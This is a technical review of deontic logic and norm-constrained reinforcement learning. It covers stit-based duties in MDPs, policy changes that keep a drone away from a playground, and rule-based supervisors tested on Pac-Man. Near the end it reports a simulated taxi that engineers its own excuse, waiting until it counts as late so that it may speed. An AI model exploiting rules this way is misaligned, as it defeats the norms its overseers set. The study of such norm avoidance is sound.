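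The same kind of weighting can also remove a permission that a vehicle needs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suppose that the car is an ambulance, which must sometimes leave the highway early. In the original model, it has permission to do so from any state close enough to the exit. In the new model, the designers can make "civil cruise" the best action after a civil merge. Every optimal run then spends at least one step cruising before the exit, so the ambulance loses its permission to take the quickest way out. This loss comes from a separate preference for courteous driving, not from the weight on yielding. Designers could add emergencies to the model and weight them, but they would first have to notice that the permission was missing.

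In the last column, different weights make refusing to yield one of the best actions, so the car is permitted to drive aggressively and no longer has a duty not to collide at the next step. The roads and the other driver's options are the same as in the middle column, so the difference comes entirely from a few weights.

The study is limited because the automaton is small, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the weights to bring out the effects, and no real car was tested. It is good evidence that the method can find unintended duties and permissions in a model that passes ordinary tests, but it doesn't measure how often real controllers contain them.

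### Duties that cover a whole policy

DAU has no probabilities, which makes it awkward for machines with learned behaviour. These machines are also hard to check, because the worst run after an action includes any foolish choice the machine might make later. The ranges are therefore wide, and the checker can discard few actions.

Engineers usually model such machines as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the action, and a reward for entering each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. In reinforcement learning, an agent searches by trial and error for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, normally with later rewards discounted.

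*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) for these models. EAU ranks actions by expected value, assuming the agent chooses well afterwards. In the paper's example, the first action leads to a value of 10 or 5 with equal probability, so it scores 7.5. The second leads to a choice between a sure 7 and a gamble that yields 8 with probability 0.7 or 4 with probability 0.3. The gamble is worth 6.8, so the agent would take the sure 7, and the second action scores 7. The agent therefore ought to see to whatever the first action guarantees. Under DAU, which would compare the ranges 5 to 10 and 4 to 8, neither action dominates.

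EAU also allows duties to include probabilities. Its formulas come from the temporal logic PCTL, which can express statements such as "the probability of eventually reaching the goal is at least 0.5". This helps with the highway problem, because a car can't guarantee that nobody will ever hit it but may well be able to guarantee that the probability stays below some bound. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, admit that such bounds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider safety case.

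A strategic obligation concerns the whole policy rather than a single action. Makarova and Abbas explain that an agent has one if following the best policy makes the formula true. The check works roughly as follows:

1. Compute a policy that maximises expected reward.
2. Fix that policy. The agent has no choices left, so the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a model in which only chance decides what comes next.
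3. Compute the probability of the event in question and compare it with the bound.

If several policies tie for best, the formula must hold under all of them, because the controller is obligated to ensure only what every optimal choice guarantees.

We can do this by hand for the robot approaching the blind corner, in the case where the person has already either stepped out or stopped. In a quiet corridor, where somebody is crossing one time in fifty, the best policy is to go, and the probability of a collision is 2%. The robot therefore has a duty to keep that probability at or below 5%, but no duty to keep it at or below 1%. In a busy corridor, where somebody is crossing one time in ten, the best policy is to wait, so the robot has a much stricter duty of care, which is to bring the probability down to zero.

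A strategic obligation rests on the assumption that the agent will carry out the whole policy. Possibilists make the same assumption when they say that Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book, even though he would never write the review. A car may similarly have a strategic obligation to start a manoeuvre that its learned policy would abandon halfway. Anyone who uses a strategic obligation to decide what the car should do next also needs to check whether the learned policy would complete the manoeuvre.

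In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose that designers make this comparison at the design stage, using the logic EAU to work out what an agent ought to do, how that conflicts with what actually happens, and how to change the policy to remove the conflict.

The method may not work for real traffic. Cars and people move continuously, so a model with finitely many states only approximates them, and any duty the checker finds is established only for that approximation. Models also grow quickly with the number of agents. If two road users each needed 10,000 states, their joint model could need 100 million.

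The approach also has a conceptual limitation, because Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the chance and uncertainty in the environment. This is convenient, but it means the model treats a pedestrian the same way as a gust of wind. It can't represent a duty that the car and the pedestrian have as a group, which is the kind of duty Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used to describe collision avoidance on the highway.

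A more recent tool takes its duties from actions classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, rather than from rewards. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) build a model of an autonomous system from these actions, then use a model checker to evaluate temporal logic queries on it. They have built a prototype and run experiments to test whether the computation is feasible. A designer who uses such classes has to justify them directly and cannot derive them from scores for outcomes.

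### When the reward is wrong

The main objection to computing duties from a machine's own rewards is that a bad reward yields bad duties. An agent is at fault only when it fails to maximise the reward, however little the reward penalises harm to people. If the robot in the quiet corridor turns fifty such corners a day, it will hit somebody about once a day and still meet every duty that the checker can find. With a milder penalty for collisions, it would have even fewer duties.

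The objection applies even when the reward is sensible, because such a reward usually expresses a mission and leaves out the norms. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that must remind someone to take her medicine, help her shower and prepare her breakfast. Its reward favours doing all this quickly. The people around it expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days and medicine to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and they don't mind if she lingers over her coffee. If an engineer computes the robot's duties from its mission, and all the best policies hurry her along, the robot is not permitted to let her linger.

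In ordinary speech, "ought" has both a moral and an instrumental use. Somebody can say what Max ought to do to evade arrest without approving of his escape. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (Yan and He, 2025) treats such a statement as an obligation relative to a goal. Its logic, based on causal models, represents the instrumental and deontic aspects of an obligation together. A duty computed from a mission reward is instrumental, since it is what the robot ought to do if finishing quickly is what matters. Shea-Blymyer himself notes that people commonly take norms to come from outside the agent.

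Adding a second reward that expresses only the norms may not remove the need to state them in logic. Makarova and Abbas treat the mission as having an explicit reward and each norm as having an implicit one, so that complying with a norm means maximising its implicit reward. They never write the implicit reward down, and they see a difficulty in doing so. Researchers have proved that for some requirements in linear temporal logic, no reward that depends only on the current state will make the best policy satisfy them. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. If they are right, the reward would have to score whole histories, and somebody would have to state which histories deserve a high score. The natural way to do that is with the logical formula that already expresses the norm.

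They call this a circularity, and admit that it seems to remove the need for a deontic reward and conflicts with the basic premise that duties derive from values. Values can still explain a duty that is about producing good results. Designers can write other duties down directly in a logic without values, such as the one in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas answered the objection when they introduced EAU. They argued that designers will train machines on rewards anyway, and that choosing a reward already builds ethical and social values into the machine, whether or not anybody intends it. The reward's numbers are hard to interpret, but a designer can understand a finding such as "the car may put others at risk to reduce the risk to its passengers" and decide whether that permission is acceptable before the car reaches the road. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add that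 "utilitarian" in the names of their logics refers only to how the logics evaluate histories, and does not commit anyone to utilitarian ethics.

On this view, the formula for "the robot ought to keep the risk of collision below 1%" means that the robot's reward favours keeping it there. If the check fails, the designers learn that the reward does not favour what they wanted, and they can change the reward or constrain the policy. The weights that permitted aggressive driving on the highway are a small example of such a mismatch. Neufeld and colleagues argue that assigning rewards and punishments to specific events can be extremely tedious and hard to understand afterwards. Both problems make mismatches more likely and the checks more useful.

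The reply defends the checker successfully, but it means that we can't read the checker's output as what a machine morally ought to do. The standard has to come from a rulebook, a law or the designers' own judgement, and the check compares the reward with it. It would be clearer to report the results as "the reward requires this" and keep the word "duty" for the standard.

A check also covers only the obligations that somebody thinks to ask about. A system may have thousands of obligations, too many for anyone to read, and many are trivial, such as an obligation to start in its starting state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a search routine that proposes obligations, checks that the machine has them, and learns from a person's feedback which ones the person finds interesting. They have tried it in a pilot study. A designer might ask to see obligations that bear on safety, or ones that are surprising.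 The second request is more valuable, because a designer who already suspected that the ambulance had lost its permission could have checked for that directly.

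## Changing learned policies to satisfy obligations

When a check shows that a machine's reward doesn't match what its designers want, Abbas and his co-workers change the policy rather than the reward, because reward values that balance several requirements are notoriously difficult to find. They write the missing norm as a formula in EAU and modify the policy until it satisfies the formula.

### From an MDP to a stit tree

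EAU formulas are true or false in stit trees, whereas learning algorithms work on MDPs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn one into the other by unrolling the MDP from its starting state:

- A moment is a state together with the time at which the agent is in it.
- The actions available in the state become the agent's actions at that moment.
- A history is one complete run of the MDP. Its value is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9.
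- The probability of moving from one moment to the next is the MDP's transition probability.

A robot that waits at a corner and looks again is in the same MDP state as before, but it is at a new moment in the stit tree because each moment has only one past. The tree also doesn't record that "wait" is the same action both times, so Makarova and Abbas recommend labelling actions with Horty and Pacuit's action types.

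The quality of an action K at a moment m is then

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′)),

where the sum covers every moment m′ that K may lead to, R(m′) is the reward there, and K′ ranges over the actions available at m′. This is the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to define the best action in a state. An action is therefore optimal in EAU exactly when it maximises expected reward in the MDP, and an agent ought to ensure whatever all its reward-maximising policies guarantee.

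Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write "ought implies can" as ⊗[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A], where ⊗ is EAU's "ought". This would mean that agents always meet their obligations, so no policy would ever need changing. They prove only that some available action guarantees A, so the formula should be ⊗[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A].

### A drone that should avoid a playground

In *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) describe a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a small grid. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one in any other cell. It can try to move in any of four directions, but because of strong wind it moves as intended with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. The policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortest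 route, which almost always crosses a children's playground.

The designers want the drone to satisfy

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75[G ¬playground]].

This formula means the drone ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.75, it never enters the playground. P≥0.75 requires the flights that never enter the playground to have a total probability of at least 0.75. The operator s-stit marks the obligation as strategic, meaning that it concerns the drone's whole policy.

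A drone blown over the playground by a gust has not necessarily violated the obligation, because its policy may still have kept the risk below one in four. The team chose the bound of 0.75 only for the experiment, and it is very loose, since the safest policy avoids the playground with probability 0.998.

To change the policy, they treat the probability of choosing each action in each cell as an adjustable number. The grid has 16 cells where the drone can choose and four actions in each, which makes 64 numbers. For each one, they calculate how a small change would affect the probability of compliance and how it would affect expected reward. These two sets of slopes are the probability gradient and the utility gradient. The team tried three ways of searching for a better policy:

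- **Line search.** Start from the policy most likely to comply and move in 100 equal steps towards the one with the highest reward. Compliance falls all the way. Expected utility falls too at first, and rises again only from about step 40. By about step 50 the policy no longer meets the threshold, and none of the compliant policies before that point does better than the starting one.
- **Averaged gradients.** Start from the policy with the highest reward and follow the average of the two gradients. This raises compliance almost to 1, but nothing in the method ensures that it will reach the threshold.
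- **Alternating gradients.** Follow the probability gradient while compliance is below 0.75 and the utility gradient once it is above.

| | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraint** | Close to 0 | 142 |
| **Line search** | Close to 1 | About 110 |
| **Averaged gradients** | Close to 1 | Below 110 |
| **Alternating gradients** | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

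(The totals are far above 10, presumably because the drone keeps collecting points after it arrives.)

Alternating gradients give the highest utility of the three, but the extra ten points or so come from flying over the playground more often. Exceeding the bound brings no benefit under the formula, so the search accepts as much risk as the bound allows. A designer who sets a minimum of 0.75 should expect to get about 0.75, and should choose the number as if it were a target. Because compliance oscillates around the threshold, the designer also has to make sure the drone's final policy is above it.

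The method was not sensitive to its settings in this example. With 16 or more of the 64 slopes in each update, every learning rate tested led to compliance of at least 0.75. With only one slope, the policy hardly changed and complied about 1% of the time.

Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the search needed roughly 300, for a total of 90 seconds. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a machine could adapt to new obligations while in use, since obligations should rarely change. This is plausible for a hospital that changes a robot's rules overnight, but 90 seconds is a long time for a vehicle that meets an unexpected situation. A larger model would also take longer. The team checked obligations on a model with 50,000 states but changed policies only on small grids.

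They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. After they put a high reward on a checkpoint, the drone had a duty to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If the drone slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting cell with probability at least 0.6. The check succeeded, but slipping north does not violate the first duty, since a drone with a 70% chance of reaching the checkpoint will sometimes miss it. To test what the drone ought to do after a violation, they would have to start from a policy whose chance of reaching the checkpoint was below 0.7.

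### Unknown rewards and a missing shield

The drone's designers knew all the rewards and probabilities in advance. To test whether the method also works when an agent has to discover the rewards, the team generated 24 random 12-by-12 grid worlds, each with ten walls, ten pits worth −10, ten coins worth 5 and a goal worth 10. The agent started with a random policy and guesses about the rewards, and corrected the guesses as it explored. It was obligated to have a probability above 0.75 of staying out of every coin cell. The team chose this odd norm because it conflicts with earning reward.

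During exploration, a shield blocked any action that would break the obligation. Alternating gradients raised the average probability of compliance over 500 rounds of training, but the average levelled off below 0.7, so the average run did not reach its threshold. The team accurately describe the agent as approaching the threshold, but a designer with a hard limit needs a policy that passes it. The average also doesn't show how many of the 24 agents complied.

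For comparison, they trained agents with the same shield using only the utility gradient. The shield kept these agents from taking any forbidden actions during training, but it did not make their policies less likely to choose them. Without the shield, the policies would have complied less than 20% of the time on average.

So a training record without violations is poor evidence about a policy if something else was preventing them. The team suggest that agents trained with alternating gradients could work without the shield, which would save computation. Their results support this for the drone, whose policy itself reached the threshold, but the shield should stay on in the grid worlds.

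### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas replaced gradients with policy improvement, a standard method that changes the action in one state at a time. Their policies contain no random choices. The constraint has the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), meaning "with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true", as in "avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". The algorithm works as follows:

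1. Find a policy that satisfies the constraint, by computing the highest probability any policy can achieve.
2. Compute the expected reward of the current policy from each state, and the probability x that it will fulfil Φ U Ψ from there.
3. Pick a state. For each action there, average x over the states the action may lead to.
4. Keep the actions for which this average is at least λ. If the state offers no way to fulfil Φ U Ψ, keep them all.
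5. Among the actions kept, choose the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if it improves on the current policy.
6. Repeat for the other states until a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the algorithm ends with a compliant, locally optimal policy, meaning that no change to the policy in a single state would increase expected reward without breaking the constraint. A better policy may still exist that differs in two or more states, if each of those changes alone would make the policy worse.

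Even the claim of compliance fails for the algorithm as printed, because step 3 evaluates a new action using the old policy's probabilities. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger. It can drive there, or circle and earn more reward. The current policy is to drive, so x is 1. Circling returns the robot to the same state, where x is 1, so circling passes the test and the algorithm switches to it. The robot then never reaches the charger, and the algorithm does not switch back because driving would earn less.

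The test can also be too strict. It requires probability λ in every state from which the robot might still succeed, though the obligation concerns only the starting state. A state that the robot rarely enters may therefore have no acceptable action. Both faults can be fixed by computing the new policy's probability of compliance from the starting state before accepting a change. Every accepted policy then complies, and the argument for a local optimum holds.

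In the experiments, Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies against the constraint separately. They compared them with the best compliant policy, which they found by trying every policy:

| Model | Constraint | Best possible value | Result of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four states** | Reach a given state, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | Global optimum |
| **Four states** | Reach one state before another, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | Global optimum |
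| **Six states** | Reach a given state, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | Local optimum, 26.03 |
| **Six states** | Reach the goal without entering the hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | Local optimum |

In the third row, the robot complies but earns only a third of the reward it could. To help the algorithm move past such policies, Makarova and Abbas let it pick a random acceptable action with probability ε, even if this lowers the reward. Too little randomness leaves the algorithm stuck, and too much prevents it from settling on any policy. On the hardest constraint, the best setting was ε = 0.4, and 42 of 100 runs found the global optimum on a model with six states.

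These models are small enough to solve by trying every policy. The drone's grid, with four actions in each of 16 cells, has more than four billion deterministic policies, so a local method would be useful there. Makarova and Abbas have not shown how often the method gets stuck in a local optimum on models of that size. They consider guaranteeing global optimality an open challenge.

### Policies with memory and random choices

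Part of the difficulty is that Makarova and Abbas exclude policies that choose actions at random. They do so because an agent that only maximises reward seldom needs random choices, but a constraint can change this. *ProSh* (2025) proposes a probabilistic shield and gives an example in which the best policy within a cost limit picks each of two actions half the time. It also points out that if rewards and costs have different discount factors, the best policy may need memory of past events. Makarova and Abbas discount rewards but not the probability of compliance, so their problem has the same mismatch.

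In another experiment, the team allowed the drone to cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. Visiting the checkpoint had an expected utility below 40, compared with almost 120 for avoiding the playground. The team explain that the drone's policy depends only on its current cell, so it could not take the fast northern route after passing the checkpoint. The checkpoint would have been the better choice if the drone had one bit of memory to record whether its cargo had been inspected.

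A policy can be easier to find if it may use memory and random choices. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reviews the known results. If a policy has to fix one action for each state, finding one that satisfies a PCTL formula is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If policies may use memory and chance, linear programming can find one in polynomial time when the constraints only require reaching or avoiding certain states. For PCTL as a whole, it is unknown whether any algorithm can always find such a policy or show that none exists.

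Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, use linear programming to find a global optimum for a closely related problem, in which an agent maximises the probability of completing one task while keeping the probability of completing another above a bound. They prove that the best policy needs at most three modes. It balances the two tasks until one is complete and then concentrates on the other, as the drone needed to do at the checkpoint. Their method applies to tasks that a run can complete in finite time, such as "reach the hospital without entering the playground", and they demonstrated it on a grid world. It does not maximise a discounted reward, so it does not directly solve Makarova and Abbas's problem.

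Random choices may be hard to defend to the public. A drone could meet the 0.75 bound by taking the safe route on most days and deliberately crossing the playground on the others. Parents would probably object to this more than to a drone that the wind occasionally blows off course, but the formula does not distinguish between the two. A designer who agrees with the parents can forbid random choices, though this makes the search harder, or set a bound so strict that deliberate crossings would violate it.

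Other work also pursues high reward under a bound on risk, without an "ought" operator. *RECREG* (2026) uses a shield with a recovery policy for cases where the agent generally does not know the transition probabilities. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers constraints that keep an agent inside a safe set for a whole task with at least a given probability, and reports deployment on humanoid and flying robots. Cignarale's deontic logic also ranks actions by expected value, but it is used to reason about duties and does not train policies.

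This work doesn't need deontic logic because the algorithms never use it. Makarova and Abbas say that their theorem and its proof don't rely on stit logic. The algorithm uses the PCTL formula inside the obligation as a constraint, and it would run the same way without the ⊗ in front of the formula.

### A constraint that the logic does not call a duty

The obligation operator ⊗ also causes a problem, because EAU derives the drone's obligations from its reward. The drone's reward-maximising policy crosses the playground about 99% of the time, so ⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75[G ¬playground]] is false. Changing the policy doesn't make the formula true, because the reward stays the same.

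By the same reasoning, the drone has a duty to ensure that it crosses the playground with probability at least 0.9. EAU therefore classes the original drone as dutiful and the corrected one as violating its duty, which is the opposite of what the drone's designers intend.

Makarova and Abbas address this by attaching an implicit reward to each norm. The agent then has a two-level problem: among all policies that are best by the norm's reward, find the one that is best by the mission's reward. On this account, the corrected drone does its duty because its policy is among the best by the norm's reward, though another of those policies would serve the mission better.

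This answer leads to the circularity they admit, since working out the norm's reward already requires the formula for the norm. The problem is worse for policies with random choices, because in some cases no suitable scores exist. Suppose the drone has only two routes, a long one that always avoids the playground and a short one that always crosses it. It takes the long route with probability q, so it complies if q is at least 0.75. If the norm's reward gives the long route value a and the short route value b, the policy's expected value is qa + (1 − q)b.

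No way of scoring the two histories makes exactly the compliant policies optimal. Every policy with q from 0.75 to 1 complies, so the norm's reward should make them all equally good. They tie only if a = b, but then q = 0 ties with them, and crossing the playground every time also counts as best. If a is greater than b, only q = 1 is best, so a policy with q near 0.75, like the one that alternating gradients found, would count as a violation.

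Makarova and Abbas avoid this particular argument by excluding random choices, so q can only be 0 or 1. Scores then exist, but a designer still has to work out which policies comply before assigning the scores.

The second reward could instead come from a source other than the formula. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, discusses a proposal by Scheutz and Little to infer what an agent ought to do from observed behaviour. The proposal assumes that the people observed respect the norms, and it may produce many false norms alongside the real ones. AIhub describes another approach, which makes each norm an explicit objective alongside the mission. Both would replace the implicit reward with one that people can inspect, though somebody still has to judge whether it expresses the right norm.

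A logic with two "ought" operators would at least describe the drone correctly. The drone ought to take the short route relative to its mission and to avoid the playground relative to the norm. Makarova and Abbas suggest that their arrangement might be better understood through stit models with two value functions, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen used for objective and subjective oughts. Those models give neither ought priority, so a designer would have to add that the norm comes first.

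A simpler approach is to state the norm directly instead of deriving it from a reward. As in the stit logics without values, a designer could specify that the acceptable policies are those that avoid the playground with sufficient probability, and use the mission's reward only to choose among them. The algorithms already work this way. The probability bound would have to stay in force for as long as the drone keeps learning, because flying over the playground still earns it more reward.

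## Rule-based supervisors in simulation

For designers who write a machine's duties down directly, the main alternative to stit formulas is a list of rules, rather like a statute, and a separate program that applies the list while the machine acts or learns. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have built several such programs, which they call normative supervisors, and tested them on the arcade game Pac-Man.

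A usable rulebook contains permissions and definitions as well as prohibitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A person sees at once that the permission is an exception to the ban, but software needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and another for what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

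### A rule, an exception and a duty of repair

Neufeld's supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which has strict rules and defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them. The logic also has defeaters, which can block a defeasible rule but can't establish anything themselves. When two rules conflict, a priority relation can determine which one prevails.

The cottage that must have no fence, or else a white one, shows how this works. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use a fuller version of the case with an exception for the seaside:

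- **Rule:** there must be no fence.
- **Exception:** if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.
- **Repair:** if there is a fence, it must be white.

Suppose an inland cottage has a green fence. Nothing blocks the ban on fences, so it holds, and the fence triggers the duty to have a white one. The owner breaches both. If the cottage is by the sea, a defeater blocks the ban without creating a duty to put up a fence. A second defeater has to block the duty to have a white fence, since that duty makes up for breaking the ban, which a seaside owner has not done.

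In DAU the ban lapses once a fence is unavoidable, but in this logic it stays in force because the rule applies whether or not the owner can comply. This is possible partly because the logic is weak. Its duties concern only simple statements and their negations, so "the fence must be white" doesn't imply "there must be a fence", and a duty to mail a letter doesn't imply a duty to mail it or burn it. The weakness also lets a prover compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rulebook and facts.

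### Filtering the machine's actions

At each step of a game or a journey, the supervisor does the following:

1. Turn the agent's observations into facts, such as "the blue ghost is one cell to the north".
2. Add the rulebook, together with strict rules that the agent can perform only one action at a time.
3. Run a theorem prover called SPINdle and remove the actions that the rules forbid.
4. Let the agent choose whichever remaining action its training rates highest.
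5. If no action remains, score each one by how much of the rulebook it violates, and offer the agent only the least bad.

The last step gives guidance in cases where Bringsjord's robots, which act only on a proof that the action is permitted, would have to stop and call for help.

The filter's main weakness is that it checks only the present step. Neufeld describes a car on a road that runs into private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary and the car has to turn back, although a better driver would have taken another route from the start. The filter may also rule out a small violation that would have prevented a worse one later.

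Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever it performs an action that the prover shows to be forbidden, and it tracks these penalties separately from its score. It then chooses actions either by a weighted sum of expected score and expected penalties, or by minimising penalties first and using the score to break ties.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as most compliant, since doubling every penalty doubles every total. But an agent that uses a weighted sum will still accept violations in exchange for points unless the designer gives penalties a large enough weight, and that weight depends on the size of the penalty. Only the method that puts penalties first avoids having to choose a weight.

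Duties of repair also have no effect in this version. Suppose a robot must wait at a corner and, if it doesn't wait, must sound its horn as it goes. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to wait strictly forbids both going with the horn and going silently. This strict prohibition overrides the defeasible duty to use the horn, so the robot gets the same penalty either way. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations with a different technique, based on temporal logic. They report case studies in which it handles duties of repair, exceptions and duties over time.

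### Teaching Pac-Man not to eat ghosts

Pac-Man collects food pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for extra points. In the experiments, he is not allowed to eat them. Under Neufeld's rulebook, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

The first maze was a grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost that moved at random. A win was worth 500 points, a loss cost 500, each step cost 1, and eating the ghost earned 200. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining score and penalties gave identical results:

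| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score only** | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| **Score only** | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| **Score and penalties** | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| **Score and penalties** | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the play of an agent that had learned to rely on eating ghosts. Training with penalties removed about five sixths of the violations. Most of the rest were avoidable, since adding the filter removed nearly all of them and raised the score. So the agent had not found the most compliant policy after 9,000 games, and Neufeld's theorems, which concern optimal policies, don't apply to the trained agent.

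In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent could not store a value for every state, so it estimated values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Over 1,000 games, an agent with no restrictions ate 1,669 ghosts. The filter alone reduced this to 43, training with penalties to 34, and the two together to 21. Neufeld concludes that training works better than the filter here, but the difference is only nine ghosts, and the filtered agent ate far fewer blue ones (2 against 19). The case for using both is stronger, although doing so lowered the average score by about a fifth compared with the unrestricted agent.

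The method that puts penalties first failed in this maze. Pac-Man stayed where he started, because there he could not break any rule. A delivery robot could likewise comply with a rulebook by never leaving its charger, unless the rulebook also required deliveries.

Neufeld then gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. In the small maze, retraining restored the original behaviour exactly. In the large one, the agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features did not record their colour. It learned the difference only with a new set of features. Someone therefore has to check whether a rulebook depends on a distinction that the learner can't make.

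### Rules that can be broken at a price

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the prover with an answer-set program. Gupta's program for the borrowed car has no solution after an unexcused breach, but Hatschka's uses weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the broken constraints at the highest level before moving to the next. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner has to take her child to hospital. The duty to the child has a higher level, so she breaks the promise.

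This also distinguishes exceptions from duties of repair. An exception switches a constraint off, so a seaside fence incurs no penalty. A duty of repair adds another constraint and leaves the original in place, so a white fence inland is still penalized, but less than a green one.

The team compared their program with the original supervisor on two rulebooks, one that protects both ghosts and one that protects only the blue ghost. The agent trained on 250 games and played 1,000, always from the same starting position:

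| | Original supervisor | Answer-set program |
|---|---|---|
| **Both protected: ghosts eaten in 1,000 games** | 43 | 31 |
| **Both protected: games won** | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| **Both protected: average score** | 1,210 | 1,217 |
| **Both protected: average running time** | 10.1 s | 6.7 s |
| **Blue protected: blue ghosts eaten in 1,000 games** | 10 | 1 |
| **Blue protected: games won** | 94.0% | 90.6% |
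| **Blue protected: average score** | 1,414 | 1,366 |
| **Blue protected: average running time** | 9.8 s | 6.5 s |

The fall from 43 to 31 could easily be luck, but the fall from 10 to 1 is harder to explain that way. Pac-Man also won fewer games in the latter case, which Hatschka and colleagues attribute to it losing a game when the alternative was to eat a ghost. Their program was also faster, even though answer-set solvers can take exponential time in the worst case and the original logic needs at most linear time. With rulebooks this small, fixed overheads probably matter more than worst-case growth.

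A third rulebook prohibited Pac-Man from ever eating the blue ghost, and from eating the orange one until he had eaten a ghost. It also required him to stop for one move after eating any ghost. In 1,000 games, he ate the blue ghost 2 times and the orange one 43 times, and the program took no longer to run.

### Ranking whole plans

A planner can look further ahead than the filter by comparing sequences of actions. Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* expresses duties as constraints on programs in Golog, a language that builds a robot's behaviour out of simple actions. A constraint has the form "if the agent is committed to doing X, it ought to do Y".

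One of Claßen and Delgrande's examples is a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, ought to do so gently. Only leaving the vase alone satisfies both constraints, so that gets rank 0. The duty to be gentle applies only when the robot violates a constraint. The method then keeps only constraints of this kind and ranks the remaining options. Moving the vase gently satisfies the remaining constraint and gets rank 1, and moving it roughly gets rank 2. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total rank. They show how to compile the ranks into an ordinary planning problem, but they report no experiments.

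Adding up the ranks is questionable, because they only put actions in order. Three gentle moves total 3 and one rough move totals 2, so the planner would choose the one rough move.

The approach also handles exceptions badly. Claßen and Delgrande consider a rule against eating with one's hands and a more specific rule that one ought to eat pizza that way. Eating pizza by hand then gets rank 1, so the agent ought to avoid pizza. They blame the ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, and plan to try others. With the current method, a hospital robot that must keep out of the wards except when it carries urgent drugs would have a reason to avoid carrying them.

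### A taxi that waits for an excuse

The 2026 thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds on Neufeld's training method and lets several parties argue about whether a norm applies. Its simulated taxi drives on a 10-by-10 grid and must keep off the pavement, not speed, and not stop on the road. The taxi company and the police each have an "avatar", a stored set of arguments. The company's avatar contains an argument against the ban on stopping, namely that the vehicle is a taxi. The police avatar contains an argument that can defeat this one if there is a parking space nearby, and then the ban stands. Working out which arguments survive takes about 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments.

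After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant where time carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, it earned the maximum by waiting for the evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late. Lateness excused speeding, and driving fast saved half a point per step.

The thesis calls this norm avoidance and devotes a chapter to reducing it. The supervisor records no violation because each action complies with the rules when the taxi performs it. Stit logic can express the problem, which is that the taxi saw to it that the excuse applied when it could have been on time. A rulebook could exclude excuses that the agent has brought about itself, but formulating that rule would require some account of agency.

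The author wrote the taxi's norms by hand. The pipeline includes an algorithm, ARIA, that learns the exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour, but the designer must supply the norm itself or choose another method to find it. According to the thesis's review of such methods, those that rely only on observing other agents may miss a prohibition if nobody breaks it. Some also can't distinguish a personal habit from a shared norm.

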